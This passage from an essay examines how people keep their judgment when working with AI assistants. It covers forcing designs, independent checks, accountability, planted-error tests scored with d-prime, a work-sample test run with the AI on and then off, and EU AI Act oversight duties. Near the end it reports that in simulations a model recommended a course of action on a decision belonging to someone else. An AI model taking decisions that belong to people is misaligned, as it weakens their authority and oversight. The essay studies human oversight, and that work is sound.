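When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the success rate. But people without AI got 49 percent of the same meals right, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost by using the AI. Across all the meals, the designs made no real difference. The averages imply that people with the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67 percent compared with 72 percent, which canceled out the gain. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, the forcing designs would lower their overall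 success from about 69 to 65 percent. So deciding first, like having the final say, becomes harder to justify on average accuracy as the AI improves.

A person's first answer can also become an anchor. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their main evidence and their confidence before they see any AI output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or reinforce a wrong first estimate. An official who has written "the third company" at the top of a page may defend it partly out of pride. She could partly avoid this by writing down her standards and how much each one matters, without naming a winner. The list takes perhaps ten minutes to write, and it covers the part of the decision that the assistant is most likely to change without her noticing.

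### Having to answer a question first

A delay gives people time to think, and a question can also direct their thinking. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions. A second group considered how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

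The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Combining them with the what-if questions may have been useless or even harmful. But people thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so an office that let its staff choose would probably have ended up with the less effective design.

The bus contract suggests why questions about assumptions might work better. If the assistant plans to "compare the annual prices in the four bids", asking what the plan assumes could lead the official to wonder whether the annual price is the whole price. Imagining the comparison with one step changed probably wouldn't lead her to the fuel surcharge.

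Forcing people to think doesn't always reduce the bias that comes from an AI's recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce this bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found a hint of the same difference between people who enjoy such thinking and those who don't. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it correctly chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement on 11 percent of meals with the forcing designs, compared with 2 percent without them. For the others, the rise from 3 to 6 percent could have been chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

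The person must also be able to check the AI's answer during the pause. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. Thirty seconds may be enough to look again at a photograph of a meal, but it is too short to check 200 pages of bids.

### An AI that asks or criticizes

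An assistant could also leave out the recommendation and help by finding evidence, asking questions or criticizing what the person has written. With no recommendation to accept, the person has to weigh the evidence herself. The mathematics tutor in Turkey worked this way, giving hints where the ordinary chatbot gave answers.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared these kinds of help in an experiment with 290 people in Britain, who judged whether a theme was present and picked out the words that supported their judgment. One group had no AI. Three groups received a recommendation, alone, with an explanation, or with a way to explore other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation. The experiment measured how well people distinguished cases where the theme was present from cases where it was absent, and separately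 how ready they were to say it was present. An accuracy score combines the two, and, as the title indicates, equal performance can hide a bias in how people decide.

An AI that only asks questions can still influence the decision. If it asks five questions about punctuality and none about disabled pupils, the official will probably think more about punctuality, much as the writers in the earlier experiments took up the topics their assistants suggested. It would be safer for her to write the first draft and then ask the AI what she missed.

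In return, she has to do most of the reading herself. She also gives up the answers of an assistant that may be more accurate than she is, which makes little sense for the monthly fines. Less help doesn't always lead to better judgment, either. In another experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, showing people part of the AI's solution made them less likely to accept wrong answers than giving no explanation did, but showing them the complete solution worked better still.

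### A separate calculation from separate information

Emirates's second laptop lets two pilots calculate separately, but both may still start from the same wrong figure. A check can catch that error only if it uses different information.

Suppose the colleague who pays the invoices adds up what the second-cheapest company charged last year and gets $1.28 million. From experience, she expects next year's cost to be within about $50,000 of that. The assistant's table shows $1.2 million, so she asks why it is $80,000 lower, and somebody finds the surcharge. Her estimate is much rougher than the assistant's table and would not catch an error of $20,000, but it comes from money the town actually paid, so nothing the assistant overlooked in the bid can affect it.

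The best evidence for this arrangement comes from accidents, which also show its weakness. At both Melbourne and Sydney, the pilots had an unaffected figure to compare with the wrong one but missed the difference. It would be safer for software to subtract one figure from the other and raise an alarm when the gap is too large. Mitchell and colleagues likewise suggest automating the checks that don't require judgment, so that people can focus on those that do.

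The main drawback is that somebody has to have the separate information, and the town has no invoices from a company it has never hired. The town also can't tell from invoices whether punctuality should count for more than price. To check that, a second official could read the original bids and rank the companies without seeing the draft, which might take two days.

### Regular practice without the tool

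Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI so that an office doesn't end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to judge what the AI does. This could include alternating between doing a task with AI and doing it without.

The closest evidence comes from the colonoscopy studies, and it is mixed. Among doctors who worked both with and without AI, unaided detection did not decline at one center but fell in Poland. Neither study tested practice planned to preserve skill.

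If comparing bids by hand takes 20 hours and the office awards ten contracts a year, doing two of the comparisons by hand as well as with the assistant adds 40 hours of work a year. The official should do her own comparison first. The town still gets the benefit of the assistant, and she finds out where her comparison differs from the assistant's.

### Having to defend the decision

A paper published in the *Academy of Management Review* in August 2026 argues that the effect of AI on managers' judgment depends on the pressures they are under. It focuses on the practical wisdom that managers gain from experience, reflection and dealing with people. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* explains that managers under intense time pressure may use AI as a shortcut and stop asking questions or seeking other views. They then gradually lose the ability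 to work things out for themselves. Managers who have to justify their decisions may instead improve their judgment. Because AI often cannot explain its answers well, they have to find the reasons themselves, which makes them examine their own thinking.

Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* that this is a theory rather than an experimental result, and nobody has yet shown that accountability has this effect on managers who use AI. Nordqvist adds a finding from the 2025 survey of knowledge workers that fits the theory but cannot prove it. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in themselves reported more.

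The bus official may well be both short of time and accountable, with a deadline in an hour and an appeal panel next month, so the theory gives her reasons both to hurry and to think. The theory also depends on the AI explaining itself badly. A fluent explanation may leave her no gaps to fill, and she could even have the assistant write her defense for the panel.

Accountability might even make her defer more. If the buses don't come, she can say that the system recommended the company, but if she overrode its recommendation, she alone is to blame. A panel could reduce both problems by questioning her in person, without the assistant, and by asking for her reasons whether or not she followed its advice. Nordqvist suggests that a manager should be able to say which evidence somebody checked, which alternatives they rejected and who may be affected. Preparing for this questioning takes time,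 and the town has to find panelists who know enough to ask good questions.

### What friction costs

All of these arrangements slow people down, and busy people may resent them or find a way around them. The resentment in the meals experiment was mild. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also reported slightly less trust in these designs and slightly less desire to use them often, but those differences could have been due to chance. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that designs its assistant to please users could make those users worse at catching its errors.

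The stronger version of the objection is that the forcing designs took extra time without improving overall accuracy. That is a good reason not to use them where all errors are about equally harmful. But they did change which errors people made, which matters when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

The total time added also depends on how often people make the decision. Three extra minutes on each of 2,000 route changes a year adds up to 100 hours, while an extra hour on each of four contracts adds up to four. The town could require the official to write down her standards for every contract, and use the delays only for route changes that involve a weak bridge or a very long ride.

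It is harder to prevent people from following a procedure without thinking. An official who has to give a reason before she can continue may type "looks fine" every time. The office would then have a reason on record for every case, and could find out only by testing that she was exercising very little judgment.

### Testing whether judgment is still there

An office can test a person's judgment by planting known errors in the AI's work and counting how many the person catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the office could give people who miss errors a break, a different task or more training. Counting only caught errors would reward an official who objects to everything, so the office also has to count the correct statements she wrongly changes.

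Peh and colleagues combine the two counts with a standard formula from the psychology of perception:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

H is the share of errors she catches, and F is the share of correct statements she wrongly changes. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means she is better at telling errors from correct statements, and a d′ of 0 means she cannot tell them apart.

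Suppose two officials each review a draft with 10 planted errors and 30 correct statements. The first catches eight errors and wrongly changes three correct statements, while the second catches nine but wrongly changes 15. With a small correction that Peh and colleagues recommend for short tests, the first official's d′ is about 2.0 and the second's is 1.1. The second official caught more errors mostly because she changed more statements.

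Ten errors are too few to estimate one person's detection rate precisely. Someone who catches eight might have a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, so an office would have to repeat the test or combine the results of several people. The office must also remove every planted error before the town acts on the draft.

Some warning signs are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend longer on more complicated work, whether they disagree with the AI less over time, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, since an official may disagree less because the assistant has improved. They are also easy to fake once people know about them, for instance by leaving a document open without reading it.

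Taking the tool away instead tests whether the official could do the work herself. She might compare bids well alone and still have signed last week's recommendation without reading it. Or she might be slow and clumsy at drafting a comparison but good at judging one.

To find out whether the official understands last week's recommendation, somebody has to ask her about it without the assistant. Peh and colleagues mention research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code had passed every test. Asking the official to adapt the recommendation is an even better check. For example, somebody could ask whether she would still choose the company if it dropped its route to the special school, and what she would want to know before deciding.

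### Work samples with the AI on, then off

In November 2026, Peh and colleagues proposed a test for job candidates that combines several of these methods. A candidate does a realistic piece of work with an AI assistant and submits it. The candidate then answers short questions about the work, with the work locked and the assistant switched off. An answer counts as right if it accurately describes what the candidate submitted, even if the work is wrong. The test can therefore distinguish between people who made a mistake and people who didn't know what they were submitting. In some tasks, candidates also have to find errors planted in the AI's draft. The designers first tried telling the model to state a falsehood, but it refused and sometimes revealed the plan, so a program now inserts the errors after the model has written the draft.

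The main difficulty is that a candidate can paste the task into the assistant and submit whatever comes back. Let *c* be the chance that this passes, which Peh and colleagues call the AI floor, and let *F* be the chance that the candidate can do the human part of the task. If everyone who can't do it resorts to pasting, the chance of passing is

P = c + (1 − c) × F

With a floor of 0.5, a candidate with a 20 percent chance of doing the human part passes 60 percent of the time, and one with a 60 percent chance passes 80 percent of the time. The second candidate is three times as likely to do the human part, but the two pass rates are fairly similar. At that floor, a test needs about three times as many tasks to measure people equally well.

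Designers can estimate the floor in advance by having the AI attempt the task alone. To be 95 percent sure that the floor is below 10 percent, they need 29 attempts that all fail. Peh and colleagues currently make five attempts at each new task. Even if all of them fail, they show only that the floor is below 45 percent, at the same level of confidence.

The test's designers ran about 700 simulations of candidates who let the AI do the work, and found that many familiar ways of making a task hard did not make it hard for the model. It identified conflicting figures, followed written rules and corrected errors in a draft when it had the source. It was less dependable at identifying whose decision something was. In one task, it mostly handed a decision back to the person responsible, but after the designers deleted two sentences that hinted at the issue, it recommended a course of action in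 seven or eight runs out of ten. A candidate who forwards such a recommendation is making a decision that belongs to someone else, which counts as a fault in the test.

Of 155 simulated candidates who copied the AI's answer, only one reached the passing standard. That is encouraging, but the evidence so far comes from simulations with one model, and an AI did much of the marking. The researchers also work for the institute that is developing the test commercially. Even if the test works with real candidates, they will know they are being watched and may check more carefully than they would on a busy day at work. Errors planted in ordinary work would give a better idea of how carefully people usually check.

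### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust such output automatically or too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

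The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets their start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU product laws. A system on the market before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

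The Act's bans on certain uses of AI do apply, as does employers' duty concerning what their staff know about AI. Employers originally had to ensure that staff knew enough, but since the July amendment they only have to take measures to support staff learning.

An assistant that compares bids for a bus contract would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 might not apply to the official even if she worked in the EU.

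### Could a compliant office still fail?

Suppose a town in the EU uses AI to rank applicants for jobs as bus drivers. The recruiter has taken a course on the system, knows about automation bias, and can override any ranking with one click. She sees each ranking before she reads the application and has 90 seconds for each applicant. The office plants ten errors in which the AI recommends someone whose license has expired, and she catches one of them.

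The office can show that it has everything on Article 14's list, yet the recruiter exercises very little judgment. Because she can override the result, it would change if she judged differently. But to exercise judgment, she would also have to judge differently when the applications change, and the test shows that she mostly doesn't. Only the requirement about automation bias addresses this directly, and being aware of a bias may not reduce it much. In the experiments with writing assistants, warning people did not prevent their opinions from shifting.

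*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and so does not adequately deal with design and context as causes of automation bias. The 90-second limit is an example of context, since the town chose it and the provider may not know about it. The analysis also discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of something.

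The two-person rule can also fail. Two people can separately confirm a false match if they compare the same blurred photograph with the same face that the system picked out.

A regulator could read the law more strictly. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a recruiter who misses nine out of ten errors is hardly doing that. One could also argue that 90 seconds per applicant is not the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. On that reading, planted-error test results would be evidence of whether an office complies. The amended Act requires the Commission's guidelines to cover how both articles apply, and those guidelines could call for such results or for only a training certificate and an override button.
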